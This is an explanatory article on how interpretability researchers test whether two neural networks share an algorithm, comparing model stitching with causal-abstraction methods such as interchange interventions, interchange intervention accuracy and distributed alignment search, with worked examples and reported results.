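# Testing whether two neural networks share an algorithm: interchange interventions and causal abstraction compared with model stitching

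## What it means for two networks to share information or share an algorithm

Interpretability researchers study how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. One question they ask is whether two networks share an algorithm, since networks can reach the same answers by different steps. Model stitching joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained map and checks whether the hybrid still works. Stricter methods, based on a theory called causal abstraction, change matching internal quantities in both networks and check whether the effects also match. Readers need to know which kind of similarity is in question before they can interpret the results of any of these tests.

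### Layers, activations and interventions

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes on a new list, called the layer's activation for that input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own activation at every layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes how these activations change. The network turns each token into a vector, which a stack of similar blocks then updates. Within a block, attention first brings in information from earlier tokens to give a vector u. A small feed-forward network, the MLP, then adds a correction, so the block outputs h = u + MLP(u). The network predicts the next token using only the final activation at the last token of the prompt.

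A researcher can stop this process partway, overwrite some of the numbers, and let the remaining layers run on the altered values. This is called an intervention, and its site is the layer, position, component or subspace where the numbers are overwritten. Suppose the activation at some layer has two parts, b and c, and the remaining layers compute a function g. The ordinary output is g(b, c). If the researcher replaces b with b′, the output becomes g(b′, c), and any difference between the two outputs must come from the change to b, since c and g stay the same. The new value b′ can be zero, noise, or the value that b takes on another input. The last of these replacements is called an interchange intervention, and it is the basic tool of the stricter tests.

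### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim about two networks is that they have equal outputs, meaning that f₁(x) = f₂(x) for every input x in some range. A claim of shared information means that any fact about the input that one could recover from the first network's activation could also be recovered from the second's. A claim of shared computation adds that both networks compute corresponding intermediate variables and use them in corresponding ways, so that changing a variable in one network has the same effect as making the matching change in the other.

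Suppose two networks add three numbers x, y and z. The first computes x + y and then adds z, while the second computes y + z and then adds x. Even if both networks also keep copies of all three numbers in their activations, so that either partial sum can be calculated from either network, only the first uses x + y to compute its answer.

The claims do not quite nest, because two networks could encode the same facts about their inputs but answer different questions about them, and so share information without having equal outputs. But whether two networks share an algorithm only becomes an interesting question once their outputs agree, and that agreement does little to answer it. Sun and Toneva (2026) give a clear example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six procedures by hand for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation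 of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count and look for duplicates. They turned each procedure into 100 transformers with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks scored above 96%, so nobody could tell from the scores which procedure a network used.

Whether two networks share an algorithm matters most to people who want to apply an explanation of one network to another. Working out how a large network performs a task is slow and can be prohibitively expensive, so it would help to study a small one and transfer the findings. Sun and Toneva tried their own similarity score on sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the milk to", where the right continuation is "Ann". Scores were high within Pythia, a family of open language models of many sizes, and within the older GPT-2 family (averages of 0.73 and 0.92), but the average between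 the families was 0.13. They conclude that, for this one task, researchers can study the Pythia model with 160 million parameters to understand the one with 2.8 billion. The transfer is sound only if the two models share a computation. If equal outputs were enough, findings could also be transferred from GPT-2 to Pythia, but earlier circuit studies had found that those two families do the task differently.

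### An algorithm as a causal model

Saying that two networks use "corresponding variables" requires a description of the algorithm that names its variables. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a causal model for this. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from those of other variables, called its parents. Running the model means setting the inputs and then computing the other variables from their parents. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a constant, so that it no longer depends on its parents and everything downstream is computed from the new value.

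Their running example is a circuit with four binary inputs, A₁ to A₄. The variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The circuit solves a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, which is to decide whether the relation within one pair of objects (same or different) is also the relation within a second pair.

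For the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second does not, so B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. If we set B₂ to 1 without changing the inputs, C becomes 1. That is the wrong answer for this input, but it is what a system that decides by comparing B₁ with B₂ should produce. A list of inputs and correct outputs does not include this prediction. A neural network is also a causal model, with a very large number of variables, so we can ask whether some part of it behaves under intervention as B₂ does here.

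### Why "same algorithm" depends on the level of detail

Computer scientists have tried, with little success, to define in general when two programs implement the same algorithm. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes two extremes. At one, every program is its own algorithm. At the other, all programs that compute the same function are the same algorithm, which would include quicksort and mergesort. Most people want a definition somewhere between the two.

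Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise relation defines when two programs express the same algorithm. One of their examples is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which can use either division or repeated subtraction. For 42 and 12, the division version takes the remainder, 6, finds that 6 divides 12, and stops. The subtraction version reaches 6 through 30 and 18, which the division version never produces. The two therefore look different, but if both are programmed on a Turing machine that writes numbers as tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, and the difference disappears. Blass and colleagues also describe pairs of quite different algorithms connected by a chain of modifications, each too slight to count as a change of algorithm. Under a strict relation of sameness, if each algorithm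 in the chain is the same as the next, the first and last must also be the same.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show that three operations are enough to turn a detailed causal model into a coarser one: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. They apply these operations to bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are out of order. The full model has a variable for each comparison, for each number as it moves up the list, and for the state of the list after each pass. Dropping the first two kinds of variable leaves a series of increasingly sorted lists, without specifying how each pass works. Merging the passes and keeping only the final values leaves just a mapping from an unsorted list to a sorted one. All three models describe bubble sort accurately, but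 the last also describes quicksort, so whether the two count as the same algorithm depends on the level of detail.

*Causal Abstraction* points out that, at the coarsest level of detail, a causal model with just two variables, an input and an output that depends on it, can represent any input–output behaviour. Any two networks with equal outputs share this one-step algorithm, including Sun and Toneva's sorters and counters. At the finest level, every neuron is a variable, and hardly anything short of an exact copy would count as sharing the algorithm. Sun and Toneva report that attempts to define sameness without specifying a level of detail lead to pathological results, which is why they speak of an "interpretation" and tie it to a chosen level.

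So the claim that two networks implement the same algorithm is nearly empty until someone names the intermediate variables. Naming B₁ and B₂ commits them to a prediction for every input and every forced value of either variable, and any of these predictions can be wrong. Naming more variables adds more predictions that can fail. How many to name depends on the purpose. If an explanation of a small model uses only B₁ and B₂, only those two variables need to carry over to the other network, even if the networks differ in other ways.

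### Information that is present and information that the network uses

Finding the same variable in two networks does not show that both use it, so interventions are still needed. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a variant of the equality circuit with two middle variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal, just like B₁. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D₂. The two circuits give the same outputs on all sixteen inputs, and their middle variables carry the same information. D₁ equals B₁, B₂ can be recovered by checking whether D₁ and D₂ are equal, and D₂ can be recovered by checking whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. Yet flipping B₁ always changes the first circuit's answer, while flipping D₁ never changes the second's, because C depends only on D₂.

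Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for an internal state to represent some property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the state can be wrong. B₁ meets all of them. D₁ fails on use. (Whether the second circuit might still count as an implementation of the first, under a freer choice of variables and more elaborate interventions, is a harder question, and it returns when the stricter tests themselves come under attack.)

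Researchers usually look for information in real networks by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts some variable from activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the variable is decodable. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two early concerns about this method. The first is that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels, so researchers introduced control tasks with random labels. The second is that even when a probe succeeds without memorising, the network may not use the variable it decodes. Elazar and colleagues addressed this second concern in 2021 by removing the decodable direction from the activations and measuring how much performance fell.

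Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran a test of this kind where the right variables are known in advance. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one attention head each, on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed opener. Probes could read both the nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure from the activations. But removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and removing a few distance directions lowered it very little, less than removing the same number of random directions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its opener lowered accuracy on far-apart pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

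The network may still use depth and distance, since further interventions inside the attention mechanism suggested that the same directions help determine where the attention goes. The experiment therefore shows only that a variable can be readable at a site without the output depending on it at that site. The tasks also depend on finding one matching token, which may favour a sharp result. A companion experiment on subject–verb agreement bears more directly on comparing networks. Sharma and colleagues trained four networks that differed only in their random starting point, and all scored between 99.2% and 99.4%. Blocking the link from verb to subject reduced three of them to chance. The fourth evidently did not depend on that link in the same way, though neither its training nor its scores revealed the difference.

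The gap also appears in a full-sized language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that predicts from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true. It splits the probe into features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate components. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those that mattered most to the model's behaviour. Removing the features common to both flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe disturbed the probe's reading but flipped the model's answer in 6% of cases, compared with 1% for random features.

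The mismatch can also occur in the other direction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in the middle layers of transformers that count objects in images, the patches showing objects reveal the count only weakly, yet changing them affects the output. In the final layer, the same patches reveal the count clearly, but changing them has no effect. Someone who compared two such networks by probing alone would be drawn to the final layer instead of the middle ones.

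*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) puts this into a scheme that covers brains as well as machines. A state may carry information, the information may be useful for the task, it may be in a format that later stages could read, and later stages may actually read it. Probes can test for the first three properties but not the fourth, and the same is true of methods that compare two systems by which inputs each treats as similar. The paper counts stitching as a test of actual use, because the second network runs on what it receives from the first. However, stitching shows only that the second network uses the information. A stitch could take D₁ from a circuit where nothing depends on it and pass it to a network whose answer does depend on it.

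## What stitching tests and why it can succeed between unlike networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015, when they found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places were compatible with AlexNet, an image classifier. Researchers have since disagreed about what to conclude when a stitched network works.

### The procedure

A researcher takes two trained networks, freezes their weights, and chooses a layer in each. One network, the sender, runs up to its chosen layer. The stitch, a small map with trainable weights, transforms the resulting activation and passes it to the other network, the receiver, which continues from its own chosen layer to the output. The researcher trains only the stitch, then compares the hybrid's accuracy on test data with that of the intact receiver.

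Write f for the sender's layers up to the cut, g for the receiver's layers after it, and s for the stitch. The hybrid's output for an input x is g(s(f(x))). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

penalty = min over s in S of L(g ∘ s ∘ f) − L(receiver)

Here L is a loss, such as the error rate on a task, and S is the family of maps the researcher allows. A penalty of zero or less means the receiver performs at least as well with the sender's layers as it did with its own.

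Researchers keep the stitch S simple, usually linear or affine (linear plus a constant), because an unrestricted stitch could learn the task by itself and nearly any sender would pass. In image networks, activations are grids with a list of channel values at each position. The stitch is therefore a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map to the list at every position, so it can mix channels but cannot move information across the image. For transformers, the equivalent is one linear map applied to every token. Researchers can also limit the stitch's rank, the number of independent directions it lets through. This brings stitching closer to the exchange of matched subspaces described later. To check that their stitches were not learning the task, Bansal and colleagues used untrained networks with random weights as senders. The penalty was high, especially at late layers.

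The researcher must also choose a training objective for the stitch. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two. Task loss matching trains the stitch so that the hybrid's output agrees with either the correct labels (hard labels) or the receiver's own output probabilities (soft labels). Direct matching ignores the output and minimises the distance between s(f(x)) and the receiver's own activation for x at that layer. Csiszárik and colleagues found that hard and soft labels gave highly correlated results. Later experiments showed that direct matching can give very different results from task loss matching.

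### Early claims and an early puzzle

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether successful networks each learn their own representations or all learn roughly the same ones, which they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario. Their results favoured the "Anna Karenina" scenario. Image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point could be stitched at every layer with at most about 3% extra error. Networks trained without labels could be stitched into networks trained with them with up to 5% extra error. A receiver trained on 10,000 images improved when its early layers were replaced by those of a sender trained on 25,000.

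They concluded that networks from repeated runs of the same training procedure have "essentially equivalent internal representations", and that two networks with very different representations would fail the test. They also considered it an advantage that stitching ignores irrelevant features. If someone adds a thousand random numbers to an activation, geometric similarity scores fall, but a stitch can discard the extra numbers without losing accuracy. This also turned out to be a weakness, because a stitch can discard any information that isn't needed to predict the labels.

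Bansal and colleagues had joined only corresponding layers, but Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, joined every sender layer to every receiver layer. They trained 16 small image classifiers of ten to eighteen layers and stitched all 256 ordered pairs. A sender layer could be stitched into almost any receiver layer at the same or an earlier relative depth, with accuracy near 90%, though they had expected it to match only one or two receiver layers at a similar depth. Stitching from early sender layers into late receiver layers did not work nearly as well.

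If accuracy measures similarity, a late layer is similar to almost every layer before it, which is hard to believe of networks that transform their input step by step. Hernandez and colleagues offer two main explanations. One is that the usual account of how information changes through a network is wrong, or that a late layer keeps the class of the image and the stitch needs nothing else. The other, which they call the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitch produces activations unlike the receiver's own that still lead to the right answer. When they measured distances between activations, stitches trained on task loss were usually further from the receiver's own activations than stitches trained by direct matching, but the gap was too small and inconsistent to confirm the hypothesis. The directly matched stitches had poor accuracy, even after thirty passes through the data instead of four,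 probably because only a few directions in an activation affect the output and direct matching has no way to prioritize them.

In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found that, within a single network, task loss matching often rated another layer as more similar to a given layer than that layer was to itself. They attribute this mainly to stitches that create activations outside the range the receiver normally produces, and they recommend direct matching for measuring similarity.

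### Different cues, same task

The most damaging evidence comes from networks deliberately trained to differ. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) added coloured backgrounds to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In their *Correlated* set, each digit has its own background colour, so either shape or colour is enough to find the label. They trained networks on altered sets that favoured one cue. *Digit* networks learned to name the digit on randomly coloured backgrounds. *Colour* networks learned to name the background colour and ignore a random digit, while *Colour-Only* networks were trained on images without digits.

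They stitched each kind of sender into a Digit receiver at five depths, and trained and tested the stitch on the Correlated set. Every sender passed at every depth. The Digit receiver alone scored 97.8% on this set, but 99.9% with a Colour or Colour-Only sender stitched in before its first main block.

The receiver names the digit here, as it did in training, so the experiment is a fair model of ordinary use, where two networks have been trained on the same data and one may have picked up a shortcut. Passing the stitching test evidently does not establish that both networks rely on the same cue. But the senders' activations may still have contained information about shape, because the images contained digits and a network can carry information it does not use, as the bracket-matching transformers did.

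The scores are also evidence against treating a negative penalty as a sign of a better representation. Colour-Only networks improved the Digit receiver, and Digit networks improved the Colour-Only receiver, from 68.6% to 98.5%, but two representations cannot each be better than the other. Stitching a Digit network to itself raised its score from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the stitch did more than translate.

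Smith and colleagues measured the numerical rank of the hybrids' activations after the receiver's first layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary by more than a small threshold. Unequal ranks show that the receiver is not processing equivalent activations, though equal ranks would prove little. When they stitched before the second and third blocks, the ranks for Digit and Correlated senders were clearly different, although both hybrids passed.

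### Different tasks

To rule out leaked digit information, Smith and colleagues next stitched Colour-Only senders into receivers trained on ordinary greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitch on plain patches of colour containing no digits. The receivers scored 99.0% on their own digits, and the hybrids scored 100% on the colour patches at every depth.

They then replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one per class, each surrounded by thousands of noisy copies to imitate a sender's activations. These clusters could also be stitched into a Digit receiver with no loss of accuracy. In another test, they cut a digit classifier, stitched it back to itself, and shifted the labels by one, so that an image of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially at later layers.

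The same thing happened with larger networks, though less consistently. Smith and colleagues used classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and on Stylized ImageNet, which alters the texture of the photographs so that a network must rely more on shape. The table gives the share of inputs for which the hybrid's top prediction was correct, and the last column gives the accuracy needed to pass.

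| Sender and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before final layer | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet (ten classes) into birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

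The birdsong receiver had learned to recognise ten species from images of their songs' sound frequencies, and its hybrid passed only at the final layer. (*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* lists ImageNet as the sender in its results table but describes the reverse in one passage.) The second row shows how much the result can depend on the baseline. The ImageNet receiver alone gets only about 7% of stylised images right, and if that were the baseline, the stylised sender would pass at every layer.

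These experiments show that a receiver can reach full accuracy without any of the information it learned to extract from its inputs, so a pass cannot by itself be evidence that this information was present. They do not show how often ordinary stitching misleads, because they depart from the procedure of Bansal and colleagues by training the stitch on a task for which the receiver was never trained. Someone could also object that no sensible researcher would run a test that matches birds to photographs.

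### One adequate activation per class

Smith and colleagues prefer the explanation that the senders' activations were well clustered by class, whatever the clusters were based on. A simplified case shows why this can be enough. Suppose there are K classes, and the sender's activations for each class k lie close to a centre aₖ. For each class, choose any activation bₖ that the receiver's remaining layers classify as k. If the centres are linearly independent, as ten random vectors in hundreds of dimensions almost always are, there is a linear map s with s(aₖ) = bₖ for every k. The hybrid makes no mistakes as long as s keeps each cluster within the region around bₖ that the receiver classifies as k.

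The stitch therefore needs only one adequate activation per output class. It does not matter how the sender formed its clusters or how the receiver would normally get from an image to bₖ. The shifted labels fit this account, because the map can just as easily send the cluster for 7 to an activation that the receiver classifies as an 8. The account also fits the puzzle Hernandez and colleagues found. A stitch can lead from late layers into earlier ones because late layers separate the classes well, whereas a stitch from an early layer into a late one must do the computation of all the layers it skips.

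Smith and colleagues tested the explanation by spreading out their clusters of noise. Increasing the cluster radius from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered one hybrid's accuracy from 99.7% to 96.0%. A 1×1 convolution is also more constrained than the linear map in the simplified case, because it applies the same weights at every position. This may help explain why noise failed at the first two blocks of the ImageNet network, although Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might have been enough for it to succeed.

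The same account weakens the usual control, which is to stitch from an untrained sender. Plain colours remain easy to tell apart after passing through random layers, and an untrained sender given colour patches also reached 100% when stitched to a receiver trained on greyscale digits. An untrained sender fails only where random layers do not separate the classes, so researchers need to repeat this control for each task.

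### Training the stitch on inputs that the sender confuses

Ordinary stitching tests whether the receiver can use the sender's activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) proposes to repair this test by adding a second requirement, that the receiver also represents similarly any inputs that the sender does not distinguish.

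For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until it becomes an image x′ that produces almost the same activation as x at the sender's chosen layer:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖ ≤ ρ, for a small tolerance ρ

They train the stitch on these synthetic images, with the intact receiver's response to x′ as the target, and test it on ordinary images. If the receiver also responds similarly to x and x′, the stitch learns much the same map as before. If not, the stitch learns the wrong targets and the hybrid fails on ordinary images. Hard labels cannot be used for this test, because x′ keeps the label of x and the receiver's response is not used in training.

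Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this on a receiver trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The senders were the receiver itself, a network with a different random start, a network trained largely without labels, and a network that relied on coloured pixels planted in the images. They measured how closely each hybrid's output probabilities agreed with the receiver's. Under ordinary stitching, all four senders reached high agreement in the deep layers, even with direct matching, so the change of objective that Balogh and Jelasity recommend was not enough. With the synthetic images, agreement fell more sharply the more the sender's training differed from the receiver's, and it dropped to chance for the sender that relied on coloured pixels.

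A second experiment used planted pixel patterns that were absent from both networks' training data. Ordinary stitches learned to exploit the patterns, while stitches trained on the synthetic images mostly did not. The main conclusions also held for other architectures and larger images.

The method has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. Nobody has an independent measure of how similar two networks are, so the evidence that the method works is that its results match intuitions about these examples. All the networks are image classifiers. No training objective was best in every respect, because those that achieved higher agreement tended to allow more use of unfamiliar cues. The synthetic images begin as noise and may not resemble photographs, so the test could count two networks as different because they respond differently to these images, even if they process real photographs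 in the same way.

### Stitching between language models

A stitch into a ten-class image classifier can succeed with just one activation per class. A language model must spread probability over tens of thousands of possible next tokens, which leaves much less room for this shortcut. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) also avoided task loss. They trained affine maps in both directions between a small model and a larger one from the same family, using direct matching plus a penalty that encourages each map to undo the other. The table shows the average next-token loss, where lower is better.

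| Models | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the intact models. That is fair for GPT-2, where the small-into-large hybrid almost equals the small model, but too favorable for Gemma, where the same kind of hybrid is clearly worse than either model alone. The Gemma hybrid's loss exceeds the large model's by 0.92, so it gives the correct next token about two-fifths of the probability that the large model does, on a geometric average. Chen and colleagues also report that mapping an activation from the small model's space to the large one's and back adds less than 1% to the loss. This is weaker evidence of similarity, since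 a larger space can hold a copy of a smaller activation regardless of what the networks have in common.

The maps were also useful for moving individual directions between models. A probe moved from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one worked about as well as a probe trained on the larger model. A sparse autoencoder moved the same way was a poor substitute for one trained on the larger model, but starting training from it reduced the computation needed to reach a high standard by 30% to 50%.

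Steering vectors give evidence about whether a model uses information, as well as whether it contains it. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors for answering in a different language from one Gemma model to another. The vectors still worked on average, but well for some languages and badly for others, and vectors for following format instructions transferred less well. In GPT-2, one feature that suppressed an attention head in the small model also suppressed a head in the medium model after transfer but, puzzlingly, activated attention elsewhere in that model.

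Features that track the structure of a sentence generally transferred better than features that track its meaning, which tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The models in each pair share a family and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the results don't show whether features would transfer as well between families such as GPT-2 and Pythia, which Sun and Toneva found to differ on the task they studied.

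### What a pass and a failure support

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, work out what a pass on task loss measures. Let Z₁ be the sender's activation, Z₂ the receiver's own activation at its cut, and Y the label. They prove that

usable information in Z₂ about Y, given Z₁ = max(0, CE(hybrid) − CE(receiver))

where CE is the cross-entropy loss and the hybrid has the best stitch in the allowed family. "Usable" means usable by the receiver's remaining layers, with or without one of those stitches. The right-hand side is the stitching penalty, with negative values set to zero. A zero therefore means that the sender's activation gives the receiver at least as much help with the labels as its own would. The formula contains no term for the input cues behind the label, which is why colour can replace shape without a penalty.

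A pass also tests only one direction. A layer can always be stitched into the next layer of its own network by using the network's own computation between them as the stitch, but the next layer may have lost information that the earlier one had. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require a pass in both directions before they call two activations functionally similar. Even then, the networks may have kept different information that the task does not need.

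Researchers still draw broader conclusions from successful stitches. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) stitched networks that predict how a simulated scene will change, and several of the stitched pairs could still plan actions successfully. They take high success as a sign that the networks have interchangeable internal factors for predicting change. Planning is a harder test than ten-way classification, but their stitches were small nonlinear networks, which can do more of the computation themselves than a linear map can.

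Even a perfect stitch in both directions would not settle whether two networks share an algorithm. With the two adding networks, for instance, a linear stitch could compute y + z from the first network's stored copies, and even direct matching would pass.

A failure is harder to interpret. It shows that training did not find a suitable map in the allowed family. The sender's activation may lack the necessary information, or hold it in a form that a linear map cannot convert. Stitching can also fail because the sender itself is inaccurate, which is how Smith and colleagues explain the result for the stylised network. Sometimes the training goes wrong. When they repeatedly stitched noise into one network from different starting points, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. None of these causes implies that the networks use different algorithms, since two networks could compute the same variables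 and store them in formats that no linear map connects.

A failed stitch between two networks is more informative if the same kind of stitch can join a network to itself. Smith and colleagues penalised large weights in the stitch between a colour network and a digit network. Under the strongest penalty, accuracy when stitching before the final layer fell to 9.7%, about chance. But stitching the colour network to itself under that penalty also failed, with 10.3% accuracy.

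## Testing both networks against one stated algorithm

A stitched network can succeed because the receiver can continue from any activation that leads to the right output. In a stricter test, the researcher keeps the two networks separate, writes down an algorithm, and intervenes on each network to check whether it follows that algorithm. If both do, they share the algorithm at the level of detail the researcher chose.

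Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, set out the method for a single network: propose a causal model, search the network for places that correspond to its variables, and verify the match by experiment. For two networks, the procedure becomes:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model with named intermediate variables.
2. In each network, choose a site that might hold each variable.
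3. Run interchange interventions on the algorithm and on each network, using the same pairs of inputs.
4. For each network, count how often its output matches the algorithm's.
5. If both networks match on nearly all pairs, infer that they share the algorithm.

The first step requires a good guess at the algorithm. Sun and Toneva point out that people propose candidate algorithms ad hoc, and that for complex tasks it is often unclear how to come up with any. Their score compares two networks without needing a stated algorithm.

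### Interchange interventions and their accuracy

In an interchange intervention, the base is the input the network is processing, and the source is the input that supplies the replacement value. Geiger and colleagues note that this operation is also called activation patching or resampling ablation.

Write N for the network, b for the base, s for the source, and H(s) for the value of site H on the source. The network's output after the intervention is N with H ← H(s), run on b. The matching intervention on the algorithm A sets the variable V to V(s) and runs A on b. Since the algorithm is fully known, the researcher can work out its answer before touching the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the two agree:

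IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ N with H ← H(s), run on b = A with V ← V(s), run on b ]

The sum runs over n pairs (b, s), and 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that choice of sites if the outputs match on every pair, for every intermediate variable and every combination of variables changed together. In practice, researchers sample pairs and accept a score somewhat below 1.

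An IIA score needs a baseline. On a yes-or-no task, a network that answers at random after the intervention scores about 0.5.

### Two networks that add three numbers

The two adding networks can also be built without stored copies of the inputs. Halfway through, network 1 then holds the pair (x + y, z) and network 2 holds (x, y + z). Each network then adds its two slots. A stitch that copies network 1's slots unchanged into network 2 gives the right total on every input, so the two networks are interchangeable by the standard of stitching.

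The introductory example in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* is an algorithm that computes x + y and then adds z. With base input (1, 2, 3) and source input (4, 5, 9), the intervention replaces the base value of x + y with the source value, 9. The base value of z is still 3, so the algorithm predicts 12.

| Intervention | Slots afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1, replace first slot | (9, 3) | 12 |
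| Network 2, replace first slot | (4, 5) | 9 |
| Network 2, replace second slot | (1, 14) | 15 |

Network 1 matches the prediction and network 2 does not, whichever slot the researcher replaces. But a single pair can mislead. With the source from the original example, (4, 5, 6), the second slot of network 2 becomes 11, so the output is 1 + 11 = 12, which matches the prediction by coincidence. Over all pairs of inputs made of digits from 0 to 9, network 1 has an IIA of 100%. Replacing the first slot of network 2 gives the predicted answer only when the base and source have the same y, which is 10% of pairs, and replacing the second slot does so for 6.7%.

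No map, however complicated, can make network 2 pass at this layer, because the layer does not encode x + y, even in a form that mixes the two slots. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both give network 2 the state (1, 5), although x + y is 3 for the first and 4 for the second. With these inputs as bases and (4, 5, 9) as the source, the algorithm predicts 12 for the first base and 11 for the second. Any intervention at this layer starts from the same base state and the same source state in both cases, so it must produce the same output, and at least one of the two results will be wrong.

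For the algorithm that computes y + z first, network 2 passes and network 1 fails. This algorithm predicts 1 + 14 = 15 for the same pair of inputs, which is what network 2 outputs when the researcher replaces its second slot. A single failure might only mean that the researcher tested the wrong part of the network. If each network passes for one algorithm and fails for the other, that is much better evidence that they differ.

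Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested two real networks against one algorithm in this way. The task was to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm works out the relation between matching phrases and combines the results up a tree. One network was based on BERT, a transformer pretrained on text, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. Geiger and colleagues found that the BERT network partly followed the algorithm and the LSTM did not. But BERT scored 88% on the task and the LSTM 46%, so it was already clear from their outputs that they worked differently. The interventions are more useful as evidence about why BERT succeeds.

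### Variables spread over many neurons

A trained network has no particular reason to give each variable its own slot. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its middle layer has two neurons, which hold the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees:

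h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20°
h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ stands for p, and takes (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Setting p to 1 should change the output to "true". Replacing h₁ with its source value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If the researcher first rotates the layer back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are p and q. Replacing the first coordinate with its source value and rotating forward gives a total of 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The network implements the algorithm, but a researcher who tested only single neurons would have missed this.

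Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation. Let h_b and h_s be the activations at the site on the base and the source. The intervention replaces h_b with

h = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

where R is a matrix whose k columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Rᵀh reads k coordinates from an activation, and multiplying by R turns the difference in those coordinates back into a change of activation. Everything perpendicular to the k columns keeps its base value. The researcher chooses the site and k, usually by trying several.

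To train R, the researcher needs labels for what should happen after each swap, and the algorithm supplies them. For the base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 9), the label for a swap of x + y is 12, although the correct totals for the two inputs are 6 and 18. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

Σ CE( network's output after the swap, algorithm's output after the matching swap )

Training changes only R, and the network's weights stay frozen. The researcher should then measure IIA on pairs held out from training. Each network's R is learned separately, though some methods learn the maps for two networks jointly.

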